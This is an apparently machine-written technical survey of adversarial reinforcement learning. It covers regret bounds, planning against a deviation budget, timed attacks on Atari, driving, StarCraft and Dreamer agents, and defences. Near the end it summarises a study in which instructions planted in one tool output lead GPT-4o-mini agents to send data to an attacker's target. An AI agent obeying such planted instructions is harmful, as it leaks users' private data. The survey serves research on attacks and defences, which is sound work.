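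In the experiment, OLRM2 and UCRL2 ran on this example for several million steps, with the attack starting partway through. UCRL2 ended with less total reward than the optimal worst-case policy. OLRM2 ended with more, because it collected reward from the risky routes while they were good and then stopped using them. A standard robust policy that treated every pair as adversarial did poorly.

This experiment uses one toy problem designed to defeat UCRL2. In the published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer called the experiment "not reproducible, not well motivated", and another asked for more problems and different degrees of adversarial behaviour. Lim and colleagues replied that the experiment was a proof of concept for a mostly theoretical paper.

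Reviewers also objected that a learner would rarely know the uncertainty sets. In the journal version of *Reinforcement learning in robust Markov decision processes*, Lim, Xu and Mannor (2016) set out to learn these as well. Xu's 2018 slides, *Practicable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the method for the case where each state-action pair has a nested family of possible sets, from small to large. The learner starts with the smallest set for each suspect pair and moves to a larger one whenever outcomes are worse than the current set allows. With at most C sets per pair, regret is of order $H^{3/2}(\sqrt S+\sqrt C)\sqrt{SAK}$. With a continuous range of sets, the bound contains a term that grows as $K^{2/3}$.

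### Best worst case or best in hindsight

OLRM avoids the exponential dependence because it targets the best worst-case policy. That policy can't rely on a secret sequence of actions, so the learner doesn't need to find one. The same reasoning applies to regret against the minimax value in Markov games.

Lim and colleagues chose this target because they thought it was impossible in their setting to achieve vanishing regret against the best stationary policy in hindsight. *Online learning in Markov decision processes with arbitrarily changing rewards and transitions* (Yu and Mannor, 2009) had given hindsight guarantees, but these depended critically on how much the transitions could vary. The exponential bounds for unrestricted changes came later and assume that the adversary fixes its transitions before each episode.

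The two targets can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose each packet can take a plain link, which always earns 0.6, or a fast link, which earns 1 normally and 0 if the adversary blocks it. The worst-case value V* is 0.6. If the adversary never blocks the fast link, OLRM learns to use it and earns 1 per packet, which is above its target.

Now suppose the adversary blocks the fast link for the first 100,000 packets out of a million and never again. With δ = 0.01, OLRM stops using the fast link after about 500 blocked packets, and its bonus for rarely tried actions grows too slowly to make it switch back. Its total reward is about 600,000, so it has almost no regret against V*. Always taking the fast link would have earned 900,000. If COM-OMD were given the first step as the adversarial one, it would come within about 38,000 of that, ignoring constants and logarithms.

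### An adversary that waits

A reviewer asked whether an adversary could inflict arbitrary regret by behaving normally until the test's threshold had grown large and then attacking. Lim and colleagues answered that the cumulative shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of visits n, while the threshold grows only as √n. A sustained attack therefore eventually fails the test, however long the adversary has waited.

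The adversary does delay detection by waiting. If it leaves the fast link open for a million packets and then blocks it for another million, the link fails OLRM's test after roughly 140,000 blocked packets. OLRM loses about 84,000 relative to the plain link during those blocked packets, but it had already earned 400,000 more than the plain link would have while the fast link was open. Over the two million packets, OLRM earns about 1.52 million, compared with 1.2 million for the optimal worst-case policy.

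The best fixed policy in hindsight also takes the plain link throughout and earns 1.2 million. A learner could stay on the blocked link for 667,000 packets before switching and still have zero regret against that policy, so low regret over the whole run doesn't ensure a quick response to a late attack.

Until the attack begins, every step has fixed odds and the assumptions of all 435 copies hold, so the EXP3 reduction may settle on any of them. When the attack starts, the right copy may therefore have had little more training than its forced share of episodes provides. The regret bound already allows for this, since it assumes only that the right copy has that minimum chance of being chosen in each episode.

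An adversary can also attack from the start in a way that transition counts don't reveal. In the earlier example where only a policy with memory can pick the exit link with no loss, the adversary could choose between north and south by a coin toss before each episode instead of alternating, with the exit losses set to match. The layer's transitions would then look like those of an ordinary random layer. A copy of COM-OMD that lists the layer as adversarial can still learn to avoid the loss, while a copy that doesn't list it loses 1/2 per episode on average. EXP3 can distinguish these copies because it compares their losses. An algorithm that explicitly tries to identify the adversarial steps would also have to use losses.

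## How much total loss can a limited number of deviations force on an agent that plans for them?

An attacker that changes one move per episode, whenever it chooses, defeats both learning guarantees based on a corruption budget and those for a few fixed adversarial steps. But an agent that already knows the normal transition probabilities can plan for such an attacker. It can calculate the largest expected loss that a given number of deviations can force in one episode, with little more work than planning without an attacker. This mainly requires the agent to notice each deviation after it happens.

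### Protecting every state at once

A robust MDP replaces the known transition function with a set $\mathcal U$ of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case loss:

$$\min_\pi\max_{p\in\mathcal U}V^\pi(p,\ell).$$

*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) dates the idea to the 1970s. Most of the theory assumes that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others. The agent can then find the worst case for each state separately, working backwards from the end of the episode. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) notes that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy is NP-hard.

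Rectangularity makes the problem solvable but the solution too cautious, because the agent prepares for every move to go wrong at once. If each of the 29 moves in a 30-step network fails independently with probability 1%, the agent still plans for all of them to fail in the same crossing, which has a probability of 1 in 10⁵⁸.

### Lightning does not strike twice

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) keeps the uncertainty set for each state but allows at most D deviations from the normal probabilities. The model is an ordinary MDP when D = 0 and a rectangular robust MDP when D is so large that the limit never binds.

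They justify a small D with a bound on how many independent failures are likely. If μ is the expected number of deviations, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is at most

$$\mu+\frac{L}{3}\Big(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\mu}{L}}\Big),\qquad L=\log\frac1\delta.$$

In the 30-step network, μ is 0.29, and for δ = 1% the formula gives a budget of four deviations, while an exact calculation gives two. This argument works for faults and bad weather, but an intruder doesn't strike independently at random, so a limit on its deviations needs another justification, such as the risk of detection.

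The model has two versions. In the non-adaptive version, the attacker chooses which states to alter before the episode starts, and the agent never learns which ones. In the adaptive version, the attacker decides as the episode unfolds, and the agent sees each deviation after it happens. The limit in this version applies to the number of steps at which the attacker deviates, so the attacker can treat the same state differently on different visits.

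Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability, and a deviation in either state causes a loss of 1. An adaptive attacker with one deviation waits to see which state the agent reaches, so it always causes a loss of 1. A non-adaptive attacker has to choose x or y in advance, so it causes an average loss of only 1/2.

Although the adaptive attacker is stronger, planning against it is easier. The non-adaptive problem is NP-hard even if each state's uncertainty set is a line segment, because the attacker divides one budget among all the states in advance. What can happen at state x therefore depends on whether the attacker has spent its deviation at state y, which the agent may never visit, so the agent can't solve the two branches separately.

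Mannor and colleagues found an exception for attackers that can change only the rewards. The probability of visiting each state then depends only on the policy, so the worst attack hits the D states where the expected damage is largest. The agent can find the best policy against this attack in polynomial time, provided each state's uncertainty set is simple enough to optimise over.

### Adding the remaining deviations to the state

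In the adaptive version, the rest of the episode depends on the past only through the agent's current state $s$ and the number $d$ of deviations that the attacker has left. Let $v_h(s,d)$ be the lowest worst-case loss that the agent can guarantee from step $h$ onwards. The agent incurs no loss after the last step, $H$, so $v_{H+1}=0$.

At each earlier step, the agent chooses an action and the attacker responds. If the attacker leaves the normal probabilities $p_h$ in place, it keeps all its deviations, and the expected future loss is

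$$N_h(s,a,d)=\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{h+1}(s',d).$$

If it deviates, it can pick any probabilities p′ from the uncertainty set $\mathcal U_h(s,a)$, but has one deviation fewer afterwards:

$$B_h(s,a,d)=\max_{p'\in\mathcal U_h(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p'(s')\,v_{h+1}(s',d-1).$$

The attacker takes the larger of the two, and the agent chooses its action with this in mind:

$$v_h(s,d)=\min_a\Big\{\ell_h(s,a)+\max\big[N_h(s,a,d),\,B_h(s,a,d)\big]\Big\}.$$

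When d = 0, only N is available. Mannor and colleagues state this for rewards, which the attacker may also change, and prove that the resulting policy is optimal. The method computes one value for each combination of step, state and remaining deviations, so its running time grows in proportion to D.

### Three steps with zero, one or two deviations

In an example network with H = 3 decisions, the packet can take a plain link or a guarded one at each of the first two steps. The plain link normally leads to the north router of the next layer, but a deviation sends the packet to the south router. The guarded link also leads north, and the attacker can't change it. The losses are as follows.

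| Position | Plain link | Guarded link |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, gateway | 0 | 0.3 |
| Step 2, north | 0 | 0.4 |
| Step 2, south | 0.5 | 0.9 |

At step 3 the loss is 0 at the north router and 1 at the south router, whichever link the packet takes.

At the north router at step 2, the plain link is safe if the attacker has no deviations left, and the loss is 0. If the attacker has at least one left, it can send the packet south when the agent chooses the plain link, for a loss of 1, so the agent chooses the guarded link and loses 0.4. At the south router, the same comparison gives a loss of 0.5 with no deviations left and 0.9 otherwise.

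At the gateway, the plain link costs nothing at first, and the guarded link costs 0.3.

- With no deviations, the plain link leads north and the total loss is 0.
- With one deviation, the attacker can answer the plain link by striking immediately, which leaves a loss of 0.5 at the south router, or by waiting, which makes the agent pay 0.4 at the north router. It strikes, and the loss is 0.5. The guarded link would bring the total to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the agent takes the plain link.
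- With two deviations, a strike on the plain link sends the packet south with one deviation still to come, and the loss is 0.9. The agent now prefers the guarded link, for a total of 0.7.

The first deviation therefore adds 0.5 to the worst-case loss and the second adds 0.2. With two available, the attacker uses neither, and the agent's precautions cause the whole loss of 0.7.

Each extra deviation doesn't necessarily do less harm than the one before. If a diverted packet could rejoin its route without loss unless the attacker diverted it again, all the harm would come from the second deviation.

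The next table shows what happens when the agent plans for the wrong number.

| Agent plans for | Loss with no deviations | Worst loss with one | Worst loss with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 deviations | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 deviation | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 deviations | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Planning for one deviation halves the damage that a single deviation can do, but gives no protection against a second. After the first deviation, the agent plans as if no more will come, so it takes the plain link from the south router.

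One can also use such values to find how many deviations an agent can withstand. If the loss must stay below 0.6, the answer here is one. Researchers who study automatically designed controllers ask a similar question about safety games, in which the controller must keep a system out of forbidden states despite occasional disturbances. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann showed that, under mild conditions, finding a strategy that tolerates as many disturbances as possible in a system with finitely many states takes only polynomially more work than solving the game without disturbances. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019) addresses the question for certain systems with infinitely many states.

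### A shop with occasional rushes

Mannor and colleagues tested the adaptive method on a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. The shop holds up to 20 items, which it buys for 5 each and sells for 50. On a normal day, 10 customers come on average. A deviation is a "rush", a day when 20 customers arrive. Storing n items costs 2n² per day, and turning away n customers costs 7n².

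These costs make it expensive to protect against a rush every day. Holding 15 items instead of 10 adds 250 to the day's storage cost. On a rush day, the extra stock saves 525 in penalties and brings in 250 more in sales, but on most normal days much of it goes unsold.

The simulation covered 100,000 runs, with rushes occurring at random at three rates. When the agent planned for roughly the expected number of rushes, it did about as well as an optimal policy computed with knowledge of them. It did worse when it planned for no rushes or for a possible rush every day.

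This shows that an intermediate budget can improve average results, but the rushes were random, not timed by an attacker. An owner who knows the rush rate well enough to set the budget could also put that rate into an ordinary MDP and solve it directly.

### How does the agent know that a deviation has happened?

In the three-step network, the packet's position reveals every deviation, because a plain link never leads south under normal conditions. Suppose instead that a plain link normally leads south 10% of the time. A packet at the south router at step 2 may then have been diverted by the attacker or have gone there by chance. If the attacker has used its only deviation, the plain link is best, with an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6. If the packet went south by chance, the attacker still has its deviation, and the plain link could bring the loss to 1.5, compared with 0.9 for the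 guarded link.

Mannor and colleagues describe two situations in which the agent can count deviations. A deviation may come with an outside signal, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a market crash, or it may produce outcomes that almost never occur normally. In the shop, a normal day has about a 0.35% chance of bringing 20 or more customers. But about 29% of 100-day runs contain at least one such day, which the owner would mistake for a rush. Mannor and colleagues suggest adding one or two deviations to the budget to allow for these mistakes.

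If the normal probabilities are estimates, the true ones may differ slightly at every step, which would use up a budget of two or three deviations almost immediately. Mannor and colleagues therefore also allow fractional deviations. If a link normally leads north 90% of the time and the most extreme permitted value is 30%, lowering it to 60% uses half a deviation. The agent then tracks a fractional budget and rounds it to a grid to keep the calculation finite. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) similarly limits the total distance between the altered and normal probabilities over a run, and includes the remaining distance in the state.

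### k-rectangular uncertainty

A count of past deviations is one short summary from which the agent can tell what the attacker can still do. *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2016) generalises the method to other summaries of this kind.

Suppose an intruder controls either the northern routers or the southern ones, but the agent doesn't know which. The first deviation shows which group the intruder controls, and only routers in that group can deviate afterward. However many deviations there have been, the agent only needs to remember whether the intruder's group is unknown, northern, or southern.

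For any group of states that the agent has yet to visit, the transition probabilities already revealed elsewhere determine which combinations of probabilities are still possible. An uncertainty set is k-rectangular if every such group has at most k different sets of remaining possibilities. An ordinary rectangular set has k = 1, because the past rules nothing out. A budget of D deviations has k = D + 1, and the example with northern and southern routers has k = 3. The agent adds a label for the current set of possibilities to its state and solves backwards as before, with at most k times as many states.

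The number k can be very large. Suppose the agent has ten rectangular models and knows only that one is right. Each observation may rule out some models, which can leave any of 1,023 non-empty combinations, and the agent may need a label for each combination. The definition also assumes a finite episode in which the agent visits each state at most once.

Goyal and Grand-Clement link states in another way, by treating all transition probabilities as fixed mixtures of a few underlying factors. A patient's genetics, for example, might affect the chances of moving between many states of health. The adversary chooses each factor separately. They found this model less conservative than a rectangular one in two numerical examples.

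However, Grand-Clément proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that linking states through factors doesn't itself reduce the worst-case loss, as long as rewards don't depend on the next state. An adversary that could choose from the same range of probabilities separately for every state and action would do no more damage. But a limit on deviations can reduce the worst-case loss, as it does in the three-step network, from 0.7 to 0.5.

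### The same problem as a game

Grand-Clément's November 2026 introduction recasts the adaptive model as a perfect-information stochastic game. This is a game with random moves in which exactly one player controls each position and both players see everything that has happened.

The agent's positions have the form (s, j), where j is the number of deviations so far. When the agent chooses action a, the game moves to (s, j, a), where the attacker chooses. The game then continues from some (s′, j) if the attacker keeps the normal probabilities, or some (s′, j + 1) if it deviates. Once j reaches D, the attacker must keep the normal probabilities.

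Many results about stochastic games, which have been studied since the 1950s, carry over. For example, the agent has an optimal policy that never randomises and depends only on s and j. Randomising can't help the agent because the attacker sees each action before responding.

Rectangular robust MDPs have a similar game form, but the agent in that game doesn't need to observe the attacker's choices, because the current state is enough to choose the best action. With a deviation budget or a k-rectangular set, the agent must observe them. Grand-Clément regards this as an important limitation, since an agent normally sees only the state it reached, not the transition probabilities.

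### Planning compared with learning

Schlisselberg and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't know the normal transition probabilities and that the adversarial steps are the same in every episode. An agent that plans for deviations has to know those probabilities, but the attacker can choose new steps in each episode.

This freedom increases the loss the attacker can force. In the three-step network, an attacker that can change only the first move forces a loss of 0.3, because the agent takes precautions for that move and needs none afterward. An attacker that can change only the second move forces a loss of 0.4. An attacker that can change either move, but only one per crossing, forces a loss of 0.5.

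Planning also needs much less memory. In the earlier example with three scattered adversarial steps, COM-OMD must distinguish 8 million conditions, while an agent planning against three deviations needs only four values of d for each state. In the planning model, the losses and normal probabilities are known, so the agent learns nothing more from past moves once it knows its state and the remaining budget.

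The plan's guarantee applies to total loss and holds from the first episode. An agent that plans for one deviation loses at most 0.5 per crossing on average, however the attacker uses that deviation. But the agent does not learn whether its precautions are necessary, so even if nobody attacks during 10,000 crossings, it takes the guarded link at step 2 every time and loses 4,000 in total. Always taking the plain link would have lost nothing, so the agent's regret is also 4,000 and grows in proportion to the number of crossings. A learner with sublinear regret would eventually do almost as well as if it always took the plain links, though it might lose heavily before then.

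## What happens to trained agents when only a few steps are attacked?

An agent that knows the normal transition probabilities can plan for a limited number of deviations. Most trained neural-network agents don't plan this way, and a few well-timed attacks can ruin their performance. In a driving simulator, one wrong steering command out of about 400 was enough to cause a crash. Attacks at regular intervals do much less harm unless they are frequent. Training under well-timed attacks has protected agents effectively in one team game, but there is little evidence from other settings.

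In most of these experiments, the attacker slightly changes the images or sensor readings that a trained agent receives. The environment behaves normally, but the agent acts on false information.

### The early experiments, 2017 to 2020

The first experiments used Atari video games, and the usual attack at the time altered every image the agent saw. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) tested an attacker that acts only when a decision seems to matter. The attacker measures how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite one, and pushes it towards the least favourite only when that gap exceeds a threshold.

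Agents trained with two standard algorithms, A3C and DQN, were tested on MsPacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and ChopperCommand. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced their reward as much as attacking every step. In one game of Pong, a perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, had no effect on the reward. At step 84, when the ball was about to reach the paddle, the same kind of perturbation made the agent move the paddle down instead of up and miss the ball.

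In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked a Pong agent only when the agent's own estimate of its future reward was high, which meant that it was close to scoring. This took about 120 attacks per episode and was very effective. Attacking every tenth frame took about 125 attacks and did much less damage, so the difference came from the timing.

*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reduced the number of attacks to one or two by predicting the damage beforehand. The attacker trains a model of how the environment responds to actions. During an episode, it compares the predicted outcome of each possible attack with that of leaving the agent alone, and attacks only if the difference is large. The attack's designer has to define damage for each task. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator,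 damage is the car's distance from the centre of the track.

They also trained a separate attacking agent that needs no such definition. It earns reward when the victim loses reward, and it may attack only a set number of times per episode. The table shows how many steps each method needed to attack. The last four tasks are simulated robots, and the last column comes from a rerun of the 2017 preference-based method.

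| Task | Predicted damage | Trained attacker | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | | about 80 |
| Hopper | | 1 | |
| InvertedPendulum | | 2 | |
| Walker2d | | 3 | |
| HalfCheetah | | 5 | |

The Atari counts seem to cover a single rally or life, because six steps made up 9.0% of the total in Pong, which implies a total of about 67. Sun and colleagues contrast their results with the 25% of steps that Lin and colleagues reported. But when Sun and colleagues reran that method, it needed only 9.0% of the steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout, so the improvement in these two games was from five or six steps to two or three.

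The counts also exclude the training done to prepare the attacks. The prediction models trained on about 20 million frames, and the attackers for the simulated robots trained on 8 million.

### Why a few moments carry most of the damage

Suppose an attacker makes the agent take action $b_h$ at some steps and leaves it alone at all others. For an agent without memory, the extra expected loss is

$$V^{\text{attacked}}-V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h\ \text{attacked}}\big(Q_h^{\pi}(s_h,b_h)-V_h^{\pi}(s_h)\big)\Big].$$

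Here $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected loss from step h onwards if the agent acts normally, and $Q_h^\pi(s,b)$ is the same quantity if it takes action b first. The average is over attacked episodes. Each term is therefore the extra loss from one wrong action when the agent can use every later step to correct it.

Most of these terms are close to zero in Pong, because a paddle that moves the wrong way while the ball is at the far side has time to come back. A term is large only when there is no time left to correct the mistake.

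The methods for choosing when to attack differ in how well they estimate the damage an attack will do. On a straight stretch of the TORCS track, at steps 65 to 95, the agent strongly preferred some steering angles because they earned more reward. The preference method therefore attacked there, although the car could recover from a wrong turn. The method that predicted damage attacked near a corner, at steps 105 to 135, where the car was less stable and one error could make it crash. This explains much of the difference between 80 attacks and one.

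Sun and colleagues checked their predictions by trying many steering angles at each step of a recorded drive. The attacker correctly identified the critical moments 81.5% of the time.

### Attacks on a fixed timetable

More recent agents can also recover between attacks. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents of the Dreamer family, which learn an internal model of their surroundings and carry a memory from frame to frame. They attacked on a fixed schedule, without trying to find critical moments.

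The table gives results on four simulated control tasks for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents overall. Each score is an average over five types of optimised attack. A score of 1 would mean the agent achieved the maximum task score at every perturbation strength tested, including zero.

| Frames attacked | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.52 |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 |
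| Second half of the episode | 0.78 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 |

Optimised attacks on every fourth frame did slightly less harm than random noise in every frame, which gave a score of 0.91. Zhang and colleagues explain that clean frames help the agent correct its memory if they come often enough.

Three of the rows cover the same number of frames but have different scores. Attacking the first half did the most harm, which fits the idea that early errors stay in the agent's memory and affect later decisions. Attacking early also left more of the episode for those errors to affect.

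Physical robots are vulnerable to perturbed camera images too. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured an attack's success by whether it caused a safety violation, such as moving a dangerous tool too close to a person, instead of by lost reward. Their attacks succeeded in 50% to 67% of cases, depending on the type of violation. They also demonstrated sparse versions of the attack, but the 50% to 67% figures are for the attack as a whole and don't show how few frames would be enough.

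### Attacking the teammates who would help

In a team, other members can make up for one member's mistake. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that prevents this. They tested it on six battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, in which a trained team of units fights a computer-controlled enemy.

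The attacker first replaces the action of one randomly chosen unit. For the next three steps, it replaces the actions of the teammates whose behaviour would change most in response. Each wave of attacks lasts four steps, and each battle has one or two. The attacker chooses when to start a wave by predicting how far the team's estimated value will fall.

Without an attack, the team won 98.7% of its battles. When each type of attack targeted the same number of steps, the team's win rate fell to 78.6% under random attacks, 69.6% under an older learned attack called EGA, and 39.4% under the wolfpack attack.

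Timing is only part of the reason. The wolfpack attacker can also change the actions of up to four units at once, while EGA attacks one at a time. Two scenarios give a fairer comparison because the wolfpack attacker was also limited to one unit per step, and neither attack was stronger in both. In a battle of three marines against three, the win rate fell to 31.0% under the wolfpack attack and 66.5% under EGA. In the other scenario, it was 84.4% under the wolfpack attack and 72.4% under EGA.

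### Language-model agents with one poisoned tool output

Agents built on language models read emails, files and web pages through tools, and anyone who controls that content can plant instructions in it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) planted instructions in one tool output per run and varied that output's position in the run. The 20 tasks, such as checking a calendar or reading a file, each normally took three tool calls. An attack succeeded if the agent used a tool on the attacker's chosen target, for example by sending data to the attacker's address.

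The table shows what happened to GPT-4o-mini in 20 runs for each position.

| Poisoned call | Attack succeeded | Agent resisted | Agent finished first | Success rate if the agent got that far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 29% |

The attack's overall success rate fell from 60% when the poisoned output came at the first call to 20% when it came at the second, mostly because the agent often finished before reaching it. Among the runs that did reach it, the rate fell only from 67% to 57%. These percentages are very rough, because there were only seven such runs at each of the later positions. No attack succeeded at a fourth or fifth call, which the tasks didn't normally need.

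Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the planted instructions at any position. It sometimes resisted them, but it also called tools less readily, so it encountered the instructions less often. Both models are small and old as of late 2026.

Attacks in *ToolHazard* (2026) likewise succeeded more often when a language-model agent encountered the planted text at an earlier step. Early attacks also harmed the Dreamer agents most, but this was because their episodes continued after the attack with the error still in memory. With GPT-4o-mini, many runs ended before a later attack could reach the model.

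### How well the tested defences work

The most direct defence is to train the agent under attack. Kos and Song continued training their Pong agent while perturbing every frame. It then withstood perturbations made by the same method, including stronger ones than it had trained on. They call the result preliminary and warn that other methods might still fool the agent. They also mapped which actions the agent chose for small variations of one image. Tiny changes could still switch its action, and retraining seemed to make the map more fragmented.

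Lee and colleagues compared WALL, their method of training StarCraft teams under the wolfpack attack, with six other training methods. The table gives average win rates in per cent over the six scenarios.

| Training method | No attack | Random attack | EGA | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL, one learned attacker | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
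| RAP, several learned attackers | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE, smoother responses to small changes | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE, varied EGA attacks | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

The WALL teams had an advantage in the last column because only they had trained against wolfpack attacks. But they also won more often than the teams trained on random attacks when the attacks were random, and more often than the ROMANCE teams when the attacker used EGA. WALL training didn't reduce the win rate in normal battles.

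The training attacks worked best when they were somewhat unpredictable. Teams became less robust if the attacker always struck at the most critical moments or chose moments almost at random. Choosing the first victim at random generally produced stronger teams than choosing the agent that would cause the most damage if attacked.

These results come from a single game, and in the main comparison the WALL teams never faced more attacked steps than they had in training. WALL's weakest result was in a battle of eight marines against eight marines, where its teams won 83.6% of battles under the wolfpack attack and teams with ordinary training won 11.4%.

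Filtering the input is simpler but less reliable. Zhang and colleagues compressed or smoothed each image, or added noise to it, before the agent saw it. Compression and smoothing recovered part of the score lost to the attack if the attacker didn't know about the filter, but much less if the attacker took it into account. Filtering worked best when a robot had to slide a plate, and worst when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. Filters can blur the thin pole the agent needs to see.

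For language-model agents, Rashidi calculates that cleaning only the first tool output would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, or 67%. This figure comes from counting attacks on an undefended agent, with equal numbers attempted at each position, rather than from testing the defence. An attacker who knew about the cleaning could try to poison the second output instead.

### From a wrong action to a changed transition

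Suppose an agent in state s would normally take action a, but an attacker makes it take action b. The environment responds to b. If we still describe the agent as taking a, the transition and the loss at that step have changed:

$$\tilde p_h(s'\mid s,a)=p_h(s'\mid s,b),\qquad \tilde\ell_h(s,a)=\ell_h(s,b).$$

This makes the attacked step an adversarial step. The partially adversarial model of Schlisselberg and colleagues allows the losses to change at every step. Its adversary can also impose any transition, while this attacker can choose only among the results of the agent's available actions. The regret bounds therefore also cover this weaker attacker if their other assumptions hold.

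The description fits best when the attacker replaces the action directly, as in StarCraft. It fits less well when the attacker uses false images, because regret compares the learner with another policy under the same transitions. An image that fools one neural network may not fool another, so the comparison policy might have faced different transitions.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often this matters on one task by showing each Dreamer agent perturbed images designed for another. Perturbations designed for Dreamer-InfoNCE cut the other agents' average scores to about 0.23, and those designed for the original Dreamer cut them to about 0.45. A comparison policy would often have been fooled too, but not always as badly.

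False images also interfere with learning and memory. COM-OMD, the algorithm for a few known adversarial steps, records the state at each of those steps, so a false image would make it record the wrong state. If an agent has memory, one false frame can change several of its later actions. This can be treated as a single changed transition only if the state includes the agent's memory.

Text planted in a tool output causes neither problem. The output is part of the agent's next state, so the attacker chooses that state directly, and the agent sees exactly what the attacker wrote.

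### Which assumptions the experiments break

The regret bounds for a few adversarial steps assume small state spaces and a learner that keeps learning over many episodes. None of the attack tests above meets either assumption. The tests vary in whether they meet the two other assumptions, that the adversarial steps are the same in every episode and that the adversary doesn't react to the agent's earlier route.

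| Experiment | Same steps in every episode? | Independent of the earlier route? |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, timed by preference | No | Yes |
| Pong, timed by estimated reward | No | Yes |
| Pong, every tenth frame | Yes | Yes |
| TORCS, one step with predicted damage | No | Yes |
| Atari, two steps with predicted damage | No | No, the second attack follows a plan made at the first |
| Atari and simulated robots, trained attacker | No | No, it stops after a set number of attacks |
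| StarCraft teams | No | No, later targets depend on the first |
| Dreamer agents, fixed timetable | Yes | No, the perturbation depends on the agent's memory |
| Language-model agents, one tool output | Nearly | Yes |

In Pong, the attack that met both of these conditions was the one that did little harm. The bounds are uninformative even for that attack, because attacking every tenth frame makes about 125 steps adversarial. With three distinct moves, the factor $A^{\Lambda+1}$ alone is more than 10⁶⁰, and the number of episodes needed before the bounds become informative grows in proportion to it.

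If the attacker can choose when to attack, every step at which it might do so counts as adversarial. On the TORCS track, the dangerous stretch near the corner was 31 steps long. With seven steering angles, as in one version of the experiment, $A^{\Lambda+1}$ would be $7^{32}$, or about 10²⁷, even though the attacker needs to act at only one of those steps. A limit on the number of deviations describes such an attacker better. The StarCraft attacker has a counter of remaining attacks that falls by one whenever it changes an action, much like the deviation budget used in planning. But planning against a budget requires known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states.

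The number of states is a problem for learning too. The Atari agents of Lin and colleagues take four images of 84 × 84 pixels as input at a time, so the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits. Even if 1,000 situations per step were enough to describe a 67-step Pong rally, and the attacks always came at the same two consecutive steps, the bound for COM-OMD would become informative only after about 28 trillion rallies, leaving out constants and logarithms.

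The agents in these tests had stopped learning before the attacks began. An attack that works against such an agent can work again in every later episode, so the agent's regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes. In StarCraft, ordinary teams won 39.4% of battles under the wolfpack attack and WALL teams won 93.4%. An ordinary team that never adapts therefore wins about 54 fewer battles per hundred than a WALL team. This gap is only a rough measure of regret, because the attacker's choices depend on how each battle develops.

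Some newer agents do adapt after training, using what they observe during a task. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker who falsifies the rewards such an agent sees at a limited fraction of steps. The attacker doesn't change transitions, and the attacked steps aren't fixed in advance.

Attackers that react to the past may also be harder to learn against, as Liu and colleagues' exponential lower bound for such opponents suggests. It is less clear how much attackers gain from this in practice. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, built an attacker that uses earlier states, actions and perturbations. It outperformed earlier attacks guided by future reward by only about 3%, and some of that gain may come from its other new feature rather than its use of history.

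A language-model agent with one exposed tool fits the theory most closely. The attacker writes the text in advance, and the normal order of work largely determines when the agent reads it, although the agent called the third tool first in one of Rashidi's runs. If ten labels were enough to describe the state of a five-step task and the agent chose among six tools, COM-OMD's bound with one adversarial step would become informative after about 126,000 runs, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

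A busy service could reach that number. But the agent would learn from its losses, and a loss here may mean sending private data to an attacker or deleting a file. The bound also assumes that the agent observes every loss, but a leak may go unnoticed.
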